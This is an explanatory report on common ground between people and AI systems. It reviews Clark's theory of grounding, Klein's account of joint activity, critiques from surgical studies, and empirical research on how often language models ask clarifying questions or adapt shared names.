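# Common Ground Between People and AI at the Level of Concepts

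## What common ground is, and what sharing concepts adds to it

Common ground is the knowledge, beliefs, perceptions and assumptions that people think they share. Psychologists and philosophers use the idea to explain how people do things together. Two tennis players, for instance, assume that they both know the rules, can serve and volley, see the same court, and intend to play this game now. More recently, researchers have asked whether a person and a machine can have common ground, and what it would consist of.

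Suppose a drone's software shows its pilot the drone's coordinates, the target's coordinates, and the distance between them, which is half a mile. The pilot wants to know whether the drone is near the target. Half a mile may well be near if the drone carries a long-range radio receiver, but it probably isn't if the drone carries a short-range camera. The pilot and the drone share every fact about position, but they still lack a shared way of deciding what counts as "near" on this mission.

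The example adapts one from *Human-AI Common Ground for Training and Operations* (Lynn, Latiff and colleagues, 2024), a conference paper from the research company Charles River Analytics and Case Western Reserve University. The paper's thesis is that people share ground at the level of concepts, and that a machine will have to do the same before it can be a teammate rather than a tool. What this adds is easier to see after looking at how much the older idea of common ground already covers.

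### Three ways to define it

The idea grew out of the study of coordination. The economist Thomas Schelling (1960) looked at games in which two players each name "heads" or "tails" and win if they match. He argued that they succeed by finding a signal that both recognise as the obvious one. The philosopher David Lewis (1969) treated an agreement to meet as such a signal, because it gives two people a basis for taking the time and place as common knowledge. Lewis thought that conventions work the same way and that languages are systems of conventions, such as using "dog" among English speakers and "chien" among French speakers. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker brought the notion into the theory of conversation in 1978 under the name "common ground". Speakers presuppose whatever they take to be common ground, and each new utterance adds to it.

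Having the same belief is not enough. Say that Ken and Maggy agree one morning in London to meet at the British Museum at noon. If each expected to be there but had no idea what the other expected, neither would have much reason to go. Each must take it that they both expect the meeting, and that they both take it so. Let *p* stand for "Ken and Maggy each expect to meet at the British Museum at noon", and let "has information" cover knowing, believing, assuming and perceiving. The best-known definition stacks these attitudes on top of one another. The proposition *p* is common ground for Ken and Maggy if and only if

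1. each has information that *p*;
2. each has information that each has information that *p*;
3. each has information that each has information that each has information that *p*;

and so on without end. Many theorists have held that this iterated version is the only proper one. As a description of anyone's mind it is hopeless, as the psychologist Herbert Clark (1996) argues in *Common ground*, a chapter of the book *Using Language*. Nobody can store an infinite list, and cutting the list short doesn't help much. Line 1 is really two propositions, one about Ken and one about Maggy. Line 2 expands into four, line 3 into eight and line 4 into sixteen, so four levels already take 30 propositions. In general, *n* people at *k* levels need *n* + *n*² + … + *n*ᵏ of them. At four levels that makes 120 for three people, 340 for four, and 11,110 for a guide with nine tourists, all for a single appointment.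 People add a friend to a plan without noticing any such burden. Lewis had in fact warned that the chain consists of implications and that nobody reasons through its steps, but most later writers ignored the warning.

Lewis's own definition is finite, because it names a basis *b*. In this case *b* is the agreement that Ken and Maggy made that morning. The proposition *p* is common ground for them if and only if

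1. each has information that *b* holds;
2. *b* indicates to each that each has information that *b* holds;
3. *b* indicates to each that *p*.

The second clause replaces the infinite chain. Two people can't make an agreement face to face without each seeing that the other is making it too.

The reflexive version leaves out the basis and keeps only the self-reference: (*i*) Ken and Maggy each have information that *p* and that *i*. "This sentence contains five words" refers to itself in a similar way. Traditional logic forbids self-reference because it leads to paradoxes, and Clark thinks this is why many theorists avoided the two finite versions. Some newer logics allow self-reference.

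Removing *b* from the shared-basis definition gives the reflexive one, which can be expanded by inference into any number of iterated lines. Clark prefers the shared-basis definition because people ordinarily want a justification for what they treat as shared. Clark and his son, for example, might both believe it is common ground that Clark will be home at six. Clark believes it because of a note he left for his son, who never read it. The son believes it because of a note he left for his father, who never got it. By the reflexive definition they have a mutual belief, but neither is justified in holding it. Justification also comes in degrees. Two people looking at a shell together have excellent evidence that they both know it is there, but poor evidence that they both know how old it is.

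### Personal and communal common ground

Clark divides common ground into two kinds according to its basis. Personal common ground is based on what particular people have done or seen together, and above all on what they have said to each other. Communal common ground is based on belonging to the same community, such as pediatricians, skiers, New Zealanders or speakers of English, and it includes whatever members of that community take for granted in one another. Two strangers who discover that they both love classical music can start talking about fermatas at once. An outsider shares less with members of a community. For example, he can assume that a New Zealander knows what the country's coins look like without knowing it himself.

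The distinction matters for machines because the two kinds of common ground need different kinds of memory. Communal common ground needs something like an encyclopedia organized by community, while personal common ground needs a diary of events that records who else was there.

People are good at judging what others know. Clark describes an experiment with Ellen Isaacs in which one person told another how to arrange sixteen postcards of New York landmarks. Some of the 64 participants were New Yorkers, and nobody knew in advance which ones. After only two postcards, participants could tell New Yorkers from others 85 percent of the time, using clues such as whether a partner recognised a building by its name. In a study by Susan Fussell and Robert Krauss, Columbia University students estimated how many of their fellow students could identify each of fifteen public figures, and the estimates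 correlated at 0.95 with the actual numbers. The students' own knowledge still influenced their estimates, as those who could name Alexander Haig, a general, thought he was much better known than the other students did.

### How common ground grows in conversation

Common ground has to grow while people talk, and speakers cannot assume that saying something is enough to add it. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) use the term "grounding" for the process by which partners establish that they have understood each other. In one recorded exchange, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car, and stumbles just before the last word. She says "have a car?", he says "yeah", and then she answers no. Clark and Brennan count his question as asked only once she has shown that she understood it, whereas a simple view of language would count it as asked in his first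 turn.

Every contribution of this sort has a presentation phase and an acceptance phase. In the presentation phase, one person offers an utterance for the other to consider. In the acceptance phase, the other gives evidence of having understood it or starts a repair, which is an effort to find and correct a misunderstanding. The woman's "have a car?" starts a repair. By repeating only the last phrase of the question, she indicates that she understood the rest.

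Understanding is never perfect, so partners in a conversation aim for both to believe that the listener has understood well enough for current purposes. How much evidence that takes depends on the purpose. Someone taking down a book's identification number repeats it back digit by digit, while a friend listening to a story just says "uh huh". Clark and Brennan stress that people look for positive evidence of understanding and do not simply wait for complaints. Some of this evidence doesn't need to be accepted in turn, so conversation avoids an endless regress in which every "uh huh" needs another utterance to accept it. Examples are steady attention and a sensible answer, which shows that the listener understood the question and also moves the conversation along.

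Real speakers don't plan their utterances the way earlier theories prescribed, to be brief, complete and understood at once. In an experiment with abstract figures, one participant described a figure as "the person ice skating that has two arms?", with a questioning tone that invited the partner to object or suggest something better. Clark and Brennan explain this by a principle of least collaborative effort: partners try to minimise the total work they do together between presentation and acceptance. A rough first attempt plus a little help often takes less work than a perfect description.

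When a person uses a computer, the person may have to do almost all the work of grounding. Brennan (1998), in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, describes a user, Don, who tries to copy two files into a directory named "public" that he has forgotten to create. The system writes both to a single file called "public", so the second overwrites the first, and it returns only a bare prompt each time. A human assistant would probably have asked which directory Don meant. Users of such systems learn to do the grounding themselves by listing a directory's contents after every command.

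### Where concepts come in

Don and the computer had a simple misunderstanding about a fact. Other misunderstandings survive even when both partners have the facts in full view. Clark imagines standing on a beach with his son, both looking at a shell. Clark takes it for a snail shell and his son takes it for a conch. Each believes that the two of them agree. The error comes out only later, when Clark asks what his son thought of the snail shell and gets the reply "What snail shell?" Each of them can act only on his own belief about what they share, and nothing on the beach tells either of them that the beliefs differ. Clark concludes that people never share a perception in the raw. They perceive a thing under some description, and the descriptions open to them depend on the communities they belong to. (Botanists and shoppers draw the line around "fruit" in different places.)

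The father and son satisfy the first two clauses of the shared-basis definition, since both have the scene in front of them and both can see that the other has it. The third clause fails because the scene indicates "conch" to one of them and "snail" to the other. What a basis indicates to someone depends on the concepts that person brings to it. Similarly, the pilot and the drone can share a readout of half a mile that indicates "near" to one of them and "not near" to the other.

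In this report, a concept is a way of grouping things that lets an agent recognise an instance and draw conclusions about it. A concept's parts, its attributes and the relations among them make up its conceptual structure. For example, an aircraft has wings as parts and mass as an attribute, and other concepts can also have wings or mass. An agent does not need to be conscious or have words to have a concept in this sense.

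Lynn and colleagues build their thesis on this structure. Speakers, they argue, do more than pass facts to listeners who already hold the right categories. An instructor talking to a student calls up concepts the student has, then reshapes them through dialogue until the two of them classify what they see in the same way. Research on teams of people and machines has mostly concerned facts and procedures: where the machine is, what state it is in, what it will do next. Lynn and colleagues think such work stops short of shared mental models, meaning compatible understanding among team members of the task and of one another, which is what puts the facts to use. They pick out three features of human concepts that a machine would need:

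- Conceptual blending combines parts of familiar concepts into a new one that supports new conclusions.
- Situated categorization classifies a thing in a way that depends on the goal and the context, as with "near".
- Concept degeneracy means that two or more concepts can fit the same observation about equally well, so partners may have to negotiate which one to use.

They also sketch a design with these features, the Embodied Common Concept Ontology (ECCO), and report a small demonstration in which the meaning of "near" changed with the mission.

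The thesis is closer to Clark's account than it may seem, since that account already needs descriptions that both partners accept. Lynn and colleagues add the claim that partners build the concepts themselves as they talk, and a list of what a machine would need in order to take part. Their account of what AI lacks is weaker. They contrast flexible human concepts with AI classes fixed in advance, which fits a vision system trained to recognise aircraft formations but does not obviously fit a language model. They argue that language models' output is full of blends only because the training text is, and that the models do not use blends to perceive, reason or act. They support this with an essay in *The New York Times* by Noam Chomsky and two co-authors, which offers an argument rather than experimental evidence.

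### Can a chatbot share ground at all?

Clark raises a more basic doubt, that chatbots have little to build personal common ground on because they have no parents, hometown or college years. They also don't belong to communities in the way that people do. An English-speaking chatbot shares only the community of English speakers with its users, so a nuclear physicist who talks to one has to wonder whether leptons are a suitable topic. Current models discuss leptons readily, but the worry behind the example remains. A listener who hears a human colleague use a field's jargon correctly can infer years of training and many shared habits, but can infer far less when a chatbot uses the same jargon.

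According to Clark and Fischer (2022), in *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, people pretend instead. They treat a social robot much as they treat a ventriloquist's dummy, as a physical thing that depicts a character. When someone kicks a ball around with Asimo, Honda's humanoid robot, the activity has two layers. A machine moves a metal foot and propels the ball, and a character called Asimo passes to a teammate. The person plays along with the character while keeping the machine in mind. Clark holds that people deal with chatbots in a similar way.

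There is evidence that people vary in their willingness to play along, and that they switch easily between the layers. When a robot greeted people, 97 percent of the children and teenagers in one laboratory study responded in kind, against 78 percent of visitors to a Danish concert hall and 40 percent of participants who met a talking wheelchair. In the study of children and teenagers, 60 percent said that the robot had feelings, and 89 percent said that a person could sell it. These answers clash if the robot is a single thing, but they make sense if the first is about the character and the second about the machine. Other researchers have objected that people may put robots in a category of their own, or that general habits of thought could explain the same behaviour with no special process for depictions. The percentages don't settle this. They count strongly against the idea that people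 automatically respond to robots as if they were human, but they would look much the same whether people were pretending or had a separate category for robots.

Clark's point about biography also needs an update, because many assistants now keep records of their dealings with each user. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an assistant can use such a record as a kind of diary. In the leading example, an assistant offers to turn down all future cold sales pitches. In one version the user accepts the offer, and in another the user changes the subject. Weeks later a pitch arrives. The assistant should decline it in the first case and ask the user in the second, and it earns credit only for getting both right.

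Chen and colleagues built 160 scenarios along these lines and ran them on four small models with several memory systems. The best score was 0.23, while choosing between declining and asking by coin toss would score about 0.25. With the full conversation history, the models scored only between 0.03 and 0.14. Stating explicitly whether the user had accepted raised one model's score from 0.09 to 0.34 and another's from 0.07 to 0.41, but a third stayed near zero. In terms of the shared-basis definition, the systems often retained the proposition but lost its basis, and the models often failed to act on the basis even when it was stated. Larger models may do better, but size is unlikely to fully explain the failures, since *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, a frontier model at the time, built no common ground with its partners despite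 having the dialogue history.

People who design AI systems tend to answer Clark with a less demanding notion of common ground. Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, follow Brennan in using the term for operational alignment, which includes shared estimates of the current situation and what is likely to happen, without claiming that agents understand as people do. A programmer who asks an agent to fix a bug needs it to assume that the fix must not break older versions of the software, and needs to be able to check this before the agent changes anything. It matters little for this task that the agent never went to college. Clark and Fischer leave room for this reply when they note that the ball and the kicking are real, even though Asimo the character may be a fiction.

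The operational reply needs a demanding test, because a system can easily produce the outward signs of grounding. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out that a language model may repeat its partner's wording simply because repetition is common in text, even when the two share no plan or goal. The paper addresses this by using tasks in which the partners cannot succeed without common ground.

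Applied to concepts, the operational view requires the pilot and drone to sort the same positions into "near" and "not near", and to draw the same conclusions about what to do next. Their experiences of nearness need not be at all alike. Lynn and colleagues require little more than this, since they look for similarity of function. A change in the task raises a harder problem. A table that lists one distance for each known sensor would give the pilot the right answer on every mission its designers foresaw. If the drone is fitted with a new sensor, the table has no entry for it, but a concept that ties "near" to whatever the sensor needs in order to work could still give an answer.

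## What joint activity asks of people and of AI systems

Even with a concept of "near" that could cope with a new sensor, the pilot or the drone would still have to notice that the sensor had changed what counts as near, tell the other, and check whether the message had got through. In *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004) describe duties like these that partners have toward each other. They extend Clark's analysis of conversation to relay races, highway traffic, surgery and aircraft cockpits, then ask which of the duties a machine could take on.

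### The duties of a partner

They call an activity joint if the parties intend to produce something together and what each does depends on what the others do. Two musicians who play the same piece in different rooms are acting in parallel rather than jointly, and so are two researchers who each write half a paper and paste the halves together.

People who enter a joint activity take on what Klein and colleagues call the Basic Compact, a mostly tacit agreement to do the work that coordination requires. Each party relaxes some short-term goals for the sake of longer-term ones, tries to catch and correct any loss of common ground, and tells the others before dropping out. Suppose Bob doesn't know the way home from a party and wants to follow Alice's car. Alice will have to drive more slowly than usual and pass up a shorter but more complicated route. If a friend arranges this for them and Bob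 never hears Alice agree, the convoy can easily break up. Bob sees her turn down side streets, decides that she is lost and leaves, and Alice circles back to look for him. Or Bob takes a wrong turn, and Alice concludes that he now knows the way. A direct agreement would have helped each of them interpret the other's driving correctly.

The parties must constantly renew the compact, and keeping it requires three things. The first is interpredictability, which means that each party can predict the others' actions reasonably well and makes its own actions easy to predict. Shared routines help a great deal, because they make even inaction informative. If a colleague who always responds to a problem in the same way isn't doing so now, the problem probably hasn't come up. The second is directability, which means that partners must be able to change what the others are doing when conditions or priorities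 change.

The remaining requirement is common ground, which makes the other two much easier to meet. When a relay runner says "stick", the next runner knows to put a hand back for the baton. Klein and colleagues think team members most need to know each other's roles, skills and goals, the routines the team can carry out, and each member's "stance", such as how tired or pressed for time that person is. They don't think everyone needs to know the same things. Differences in training can improve a team's work if its members work to reconcile their views.

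Teams maintain common ground in six ways. They prepare together, insert reminders and clarifications as they go, tell one another about changes that someone missed, monitor one another, watch for signs that they no longer understand things the same way, and restore that shared understanding when they lose it. They have to keep doing this because people lose common ground even while they are building it, as they see different data and interpret the same data differently. Coordination also takes time. Four runners can share a 400-metre relay, but 24 would lose more time handing over the baton than they gained from being less tired.

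### How a breakdown goes unnoticed

Klein and colleagues saw one kind of failure so often in the incidents they studied that they named it the Fundamental Common Ground Breakdown. Person A believes that person B knows something. B doesn't know it and doesn't realize he should, so he doesn't ask. A takes this as confirmation that B knows. A then interprets whatever B says and does on that false assumption, explaining away the oddities until something happens that makes no sense.

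In their leading example, Gary gives a talk in Scotland and is invited to repeat it in Vienna. He can't go, so his colleague Dave agrees to take his place. Dave has no time to prepare a talk, but Gary tells him he only needs to repeat the Scottish one. Gary asks Veronica, his production associate, to give Dave the presentation. By "presentation" Gary means everything he used in Scotland, including the handouts for a decision-making exercise. Veronica thinks he means the presentation file, so she sends only that.

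At this point everybody has done what was asked. Veronica has no reason to mention the handouts, since nobody told her they were part of the request. Dave can't ask for them because he has never heard of the exercise. Dave confirms that he got the materials from Veronica, and Gary assumes he has the full set. The day before the flight, Gary drops in and finds Dave under pressure, with material still to pull together. Surprised, Gary checks that the presentation arrived. They go through it slide by slide, and the mistake comes out only when Gary asks where the exercise is.

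In Clark's "joint action ladder", a person responding properly to a message must attend to it, perceive what it contains, understand it and act on it. It is fairly safe to infer a lower step from a higher one, since somebody who acts on a message has probably understood it. Gary made the riskier inference up the ladder when he took the arrival of the materials as evidence that Veronica had understood him. Klein and colleagues doubt that a rule of reporting back would have helped much, because Veronica would have listed what she sent only if she was unsure what to send, and then she would have asked. They think Gary could best have avoided the problem by explaining his purpose, which was for Dave to run the same program in Vienna that Gary had run in Scotland.

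They classify this as confusion over who knows what. But it began with a concept, because Gary and Veronica used one word for two different collections of material. The remedy fits this reading, since Veronica could have worked out what the word should cover if she had known the purpose.

In a similar case they describe, a captain in a flight simulator suspects that fuel is leaking from one wing. He reasons that a lighter wing would make the plane handle differently, so he asks the first officer, who is flying, whether he is having any trouble. The first officer says no. The plane is handling badly, but he is managing to keep it level, and he assumes that the others already know about the leak. The crew takes another ten minutes to confirm the leak. The captain had used "trouble" to mean that the plane was out of balance, but the first officer took it to mean that he could not control the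 plane.

### Objections from the operating room

Some researchers who study people at work think common ground explains much less than this. *Dissecting Common Ground* (Koschmann, Goodwin and colleagues, 2001) analyses a conversation during a gallbladder operation at a teaching hospital. The surgeons worked through small openings and watched a camera image on monitors. People on opposite sides of the table looked at different monitors, and those on one side saw the image upside down. Their hands were mostly busy, so they could seldom point. The attending surgeon had done 1,200 to 1,300 of these operations and the resident had taken part in 80 or 90, while the medical student who held the camera had never been in surgery before.

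The resident tried to show the student the cystic artery, which supplies blood to the gallbladder. The team had to clip and cut it, and clipping the wrong vessel could cause serious complications. The resident indicated the artery six times before the student gave a tentative sign of seeing it.

Clark had earlier developed a model of such episodes with Catherine Marshall. In it, a speaker can refer to something the listener is not yet looking at, provided the listener can locate it. If the reference fails, the speaker repairs it by getting both of them to attend to the thing at once. Koschmann and colleagues ask what "locatable" could mean for someone who has never seen a cystic artery on a screen. The student's eyesight was fine, but if locating the artery also requires seeing the image as a trained surgeon does, then the model assumes something about as complicated as the mutual understanding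 it was meant to explain.

The resident's efforts to teach the student then led the attending surgeon to question whether this was the cystic artery. The attending said "that may be right", and the resident apparently heard the start of "right hepatic", the name of a different artery. The two surgeons had seemed to agree until the resident had to point out the artery to the student. They decided to keep looking.

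Koschmann and LeBaron went further in *Reconsidering Common Ground* (2003). After having difficulty applying Clark's theory to a recording of abdominal surgery, they concluded that common ground is a "confusing metaphor" that researchers should learn to do without. They objected partly because nobody can observe common ground, directly or indirectly, in what people say. Koschmann added in *The Trouble with Common Ground* (2016) that the model does not adequately explain how meaning develops from one turn of a conversation to the next.

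In *Reconsidering Clark's Theory in CSCW*, Nova, Sangin and Dillenbourg reply that the critics read Clark's theory as being too much about what is in people's minds. CSCW is computer-supported cooperative work, the field where much of this dispute took place. In Clark's later work, people coordinate through explicit agreements, conventions, precedents, and features of a situation that make the next step obvious. Researchers can observe the agreements and the features of the situation. Nova and colleagues had ten groups of three students search a campus for a virtual object, using a tablet computer each, and then explain a replay of the game. The players most often cited the plan they had made beforehand, followed by the messages they had sent one another. Researchers can therefore identify what people rely on to coordinate, but this only partly answers the objection, because the players explained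 their coordination in hindsight and Koschmann and LeBaron had looked for common ground in the interaction itself.

The objection seriously weakens common ground as an explanation. Saying that a team failed because it lacked common ground only restates the failure, unless one can specify what its members did not share and how that could be observed. But the objection barely applies to most of the duties listed by Klein and colleagues, such as reporting a change or checking that a message arrived, because others can see whether people do them.

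*Can You See the Cystic Artery Yet?* (Koschmann, LeBaron and colleagues, 2011) describes a surgical team that had to agree on what would count as the relevant objects for the work at hand. The tissue was visible on the student's monitor, but he lacked a way of grouping what he saw that would pick out an artery. This is also consistent with the thesis about concepts, and it is close to what Lynn and colleagues say about partners who build concepts together. The two camps overlap, since Paul Feltovich co-wrote both the 2001 surgery paper and the chapter with Klein, which cites the surgery as a warning that people can wrongly believe they are seeing the same thing.

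In *Awareness and teamwork in computer-supported collaborations*, Carroll, Rosson and colleagues (2005) object instead that "people share activities and not merely concepts". They mainly dispute the idea that a team works well because its members have the same knowledge. Real teams divide their knowledge on purpose, and groups often do badly because they keep going over what everybody knows and never pool the rest. Carroll and colleagues imagine firefighters cutting a firebreak when the wind suddenly shifts. A meteorologist tells them to angle the break toward the river, and they do so without understanding what the weather is doing. In their view, common ground is only one of four supports for teamwork. The others are the habits of a shared profession, the trust people build by helping one another, and the way hard work in a team changes its members.

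The firefighters are invented, so they illustrate the argument without testing it. The point about divided knowledge is still right, and it limits the thesis. Partners need not share every concept, and sharing concepts won't be enough if they don't trust each other. But the firefighters and the meteorologist do share a concept that matters here, since they all class the gusts as a weather problem and know whose job that is. The criticism about evidence may be more troubling. Carroll and colleagues point out that short laboratory tasks leave little room for trust, professional habit or personal growth to have an effect, and most experiments on common ground with AI systems are tasks of this kind.

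### Do machines do their share?

Klein and colleagues describe a simulator study in which the automation failed to maintain common ground with the pilot. A pilot enters the altitude limits for an approach to one runway, and a controller then switches the plane to another. The limits still apply, and a human copilot would be expected to know this. But when the pilot enters the new runway, the automation deletes the limits, and the only sign is that two indications vanish from the display. Of 18 experienced pilots, four never noticed the deletion, and 12 of the other 14 noticed too late to keep the plane within the limits. The pilots assumed that the automation still had the limits, and nothing prompted them to check. This is the same kind of breakdown as in the Vienna example, with the computer in Veronica's role.

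In 2004 they saw no existing or foreseeable machine that could enter fully into the Basic Compact. Some of their reasons are weaker now. They noted that a navigation service could find the fastest or shortest route but not the least confusing one, because that depends on which landmarks the traveller will recognise. A language model can ask the traveller, though evidence since then suggests that models often don't.

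Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, made an early attempt to measure how often a language model uses grounding acts compared with people. They took 300 recorded conversations in which one person, the expert, gave another emotional support, taught them English or asked them to donate to charity. At each of the expert's turns, they gave GPT-3.5 the conversation so far and had it write the next message. They then counted three kinds of grounding act in both versions: requests for clarification, follow-up questions, and messages that only acknowledged what the other person had said. GPT-3.5's messages were on average 77.5 percent less likely to contain a grounding act. In the emotional-support conversations, human supporters asked follow-up questions in 28 percent of their turns, compared with 11 percent for GPT-3.5. They asked for clarification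 in 3 percent of their turns, while GPT-3.5 never did.

The model also asked its questions at different points than the human experts did. Their agreement on when to ask a follow-up was about 0.11, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Some disagreement is to be expected, because there is often more than one good moment for a question. In a comparison between people on the emotional-support conversations, agreement averaged only about 0.38 across the three acts.

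Shaikh and colleagues' more lasting result is that preference training worsened a small open model's agreement with humans about grounding. This training pushes a model toward the kind of answer that raters like better, and the longer it went on, the worse the agreement became. An earlier stage of training, in which the model imitated example conversations, made no difference. In the preference data, 18 percent of the rejected answers contained a question, against 14 percent of the preferred ones. This makes sense if raters compare single replies, because the benefit of a clarifying question comes a turn later. Telling GPT-3.5 to ask more questions raised its rate of follow-ups to 42 percent, well above the human rate, and its few requests for clarification matched the human ones slightly worse than chance.

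That experiment had a model continue other people's conversations. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) instead labelled logs of real use of ChatGPT and Bing Chat, and compared them with conversations in which a person played the assistant.

| | Language model as assistant | Person as assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's turns that ask for clarification | 2% | 2% |
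| User's turns that ask for clarification | 6% | 3% |
| User's turns that correct the assistant or reword a request | 23% | 7% |
| Assistant's turns that give more than the user asked for | 45% | 5% |
| User's follow-ups for each one by the assistant | 15.6 | 1.7 |

Their headline finding is that language models were three times less likely than humans to start a clarification, but the humans in that comparison were the models' own users. Human assistants asked for clarification just as rarely as the models did, so the count alone doesn't show that models neglect this duty. The datasets also involved different tasks, which makes direct comparison difficult. A language model did the labelling, and its errors could matter a good deal because clarification happens in only one turn out of fifty.

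The third row of the table is better evidence of a problem, because people had to correct or reword much more often with a model than with a human assistant. This suggests that the models should have been asking more questions than human assistants needed to. Many users also gave up and started again. Among people who used ChatGPT more than once, about 11 percent of sessions began with a new attempt at a request from the previous half hour. A ChatGPT user's turn had a 12 percent chance of being a correction or rewording at the start of a conversation, and a 30 percent chance if the user's previous turn had been one. Early failures may cause later ones, as Shaikh and colleagues suggest, but hard requests that go wrong repeatedly would produce the same pattern.

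The models gave long answers instead of asking questions. A long answer can partly replace a clarifying question, since it covers several readings of a request and lets the user pick one. This may even save effort overall when reading is quick and a wrong guess does little harm. But it leaves most of the remaining work to the user, and it would be a poor method when a wrong guess is dangerous, such as a guess about which of two runways a pilot meant.

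Shaikh and colleagues also built RIFTS, a test made from 1,740 opening requests in the ChatGPT logs. The right response to each request is to ask for clarification, ask a follow-up question, or do neither. For example, "I need to remove a heart" calls for clarification because it could be about surgery or a drawing. The models tested, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the reasoning model o3-mini, scored 23 percent on average, while random guessing would score 33 percent. They were right 96 percent of the time when no question was needed and 2 percent when one was.

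The 2 percent figure probably makes the models look worse than they were. Shaikh and colleagues selected the requests with a second model that predicted how each user would react, and its predictions were only modestly better than chance. "What causes tailbone pain?" counts as a request that needs clarification, though plenty of people would be happy with a general answer. Still, a system that almost never asks for clarification can't be distinguishing clear requests from unclear ones. When the researchers used a similar predictor to decide when a small model should be told to ask, the small model's score rose to 54 percent. Some of that gain was to be expected because similar predictors had chosen the test items, but it shows that the small model could ask for clarification when another system decided that it should.

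Designers can supply some of the missing background in advance. Kelley, De Cremer and Riedl (2025), in *Personalized AI Scaffolds Synergistic Multi-Turn Collaboration in Creative Work*, had 331 people write a marketing campaign for an imaginary maker of lab-grown meat. Those whose assistant had a profile of them, drawn from a survey and an interview, wrote better campaigns than those with a generic assistant. The profile's effect on the assistant's replies was strongest in about the first three turns and then faded. A profile adds to the common ground that partners start with, but they still have to deal with misunderstandings that come up later.

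### A puzzle that needs two

*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* tests whether partners end up understanding each other, which counts of questions can't show. It uses a puzzle adapted from research on human pairs. One partner, the Helper, sees a target made of four patterned blocks. The other, the Worker, can't see the target and has 24 pieces, many of which look alike. They communicate by text. After a practice round, they solve four puzzles that use the same pieces in new arrangements, so a pair can make the task easier by learning which pieces matter and what to call them.

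The study paired 40 people in Britain with GPT-4.1. Half the people were Helpers and half were Workers. In half the pairs, the Helper received a snapshot of the Worker's board whenever the Worker sent a message. In the other half, the Helper saw only the Worker's messages. This made four groups of ten people each.

Pairs with a shared view completed significantly more puzzles correctly. The display showed the Helper what the Worker had done with the last instruction, which is evidence from the top of the ladder, and a misplaced piece revealed a misunderstanding at once. A shared view doesn't always provide such evidence. Klein and colleagues, who warn that a common picture is not common ground, describe a military exercise in which everyone could see the same large map of the battlefield. When an important event appeared on it, the brigade commander still radioed a member of his staff to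 point it out, because he couldn't tell whether the man had noticed.

Accuracy did not improve from the first puzzle to the last, with or without the shared view. Human Helpers with a shared view did use fewer words as they went on. GPT-4.1 as Helper used fewer words over time only when it could not see the board, and the paper attributes this to a lack of grounding behaviour such as asking for clarification.

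In earlier studies, human pairs who lost sight of each other's work made up for it by talking more, with more confirmations, descriptions and questions. Pairs with GPT-4.1 used about as many words without the shared view as with it, and when GPT-4.1 was the Worker, both sides clarified and repaired less without it. In the logs, one person who couldn't tell whether a piece was in the right place asked "is that right?" GPT-4.1 replied that it couldn't see the person's progress and went straight on to the next piece. Another person told GPT-4.1 to rotate a piece by 90 degrees and had to give the same correction in the next puzzle. People may have stopped asking because asking didn't help, though this is the paper's speculation. If so, GPT-4.1 both neglected its own share of the grounding and discouraged people from doing theirs.

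With only ten people per group, the study could detect the large difference that the shared view made, but it could easily have missed a modest improvement over the four puzzles, so the lack of learning is weaker evidence. The study also ran no human pairs on its version of the task, so the comparison with people rests on earlier experiments, many of which used speech. GPT-4.1 is several generations old by late 2026, and the paper limits its findings to that model. GPT-5.2 also failed to build common ground with its partners, so the problem did outlast GPT-4.1 to some extent, but neither result is much evidence about the models released in the second half of 2026.

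The partners did converge in how they referred to pieces, mostly because the people adapted. When GPT-4.1 was the Worker, it placed pieces using code that required an ID number for each, and it mentioned these numbers in its messages. People began using them in instructions such as "put ID0 on 0,0". When people could not see the board, they seemed to use the numbers more as the puzzles went on, although the increase was not statistically significant. The numbers saved typing, but people had to memorise them, and some asked GPT-4.1 for a list. GPT-4.1 adapted much less. After people had shortened a piece's name to "the checkerboard", it kept writing "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern".

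## How partners settle on names for things, and whether AI partners do

Psychologists have studied since the 1960s how people shorten a description like "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern" to "the checkerboard". They use the reference game, an experiment in which one partner, the director, describes items so that the other, the matcher, can pick them out. The partners usually go through the same items several times, which lets researchers see how a name develops.

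### How people arrive at a name

In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) seated pairs of students with a screen between them and gave each student the same 12 cards. Each card showed a tangram, a figure built from simple geometric shapes that has no standard name but may look like a person or an animal. One student, the director, had to get the other, the matcher, to put the cards in a particular order, and they could talk as much as they liked. Eight pairs played six rounds, with the same figures in a new order each time.

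Directors used an average of 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth. One director began with "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front" and ended with "the ice skater". The share of placements in which the director offered a description and the matcher just said "okay" rose from 18 percent in the first round to 88 percent by the fifth.

Within a round, pairs needed fewer words for the later figures partly because fewer cards remained. But every round began with all 12 cards, so this can't explain why the sixth round took so many fewer words than the first.

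The matchers helped settle the descriptions. In one exchange the director said "the rabbit" and the matcher answered with only a drawn-out "uh". The director added that the rabbit was asleep, with its ears and head pointing down, and the matcher said "okay". Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer had earlier found that speakers shortened their descriptions only if the listener could talk back. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs think a matcher who says "okay" is accepting the placement of the card and also agreeing, at least for now, to see the figure as the director does.

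Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark (1996) used the term "conceptual pact" for a temporary agreement between particular partners on how to see and name a thing. In their experiments, people who had been calling a picture "the shoe" switched to something like "the penny loafer" when other shoes appeared. They were slower to switch from a specific name to a general one. People who had needed a name such as "collie", because there were two dogs, often kept using it when "dog" would have been enough. A pact could explain this, but people often give more detail than they need, so the evidence is weaker than it looks.

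A name can also stick simply because someone has come to associate it with an object. *When conceptual pacts are broken*, a paper on how listeners understand repeated names, calls this precedent and distinguishes it from a pact. A precedent should work equally well whoever uses the name, while a pact applies only to the people who made it. A pact is also narrower than a convention that a whole community follows, such as calling dogs "dogs", although several papers on AI use "convention" for both.

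### Measuring whether partners reuse a name

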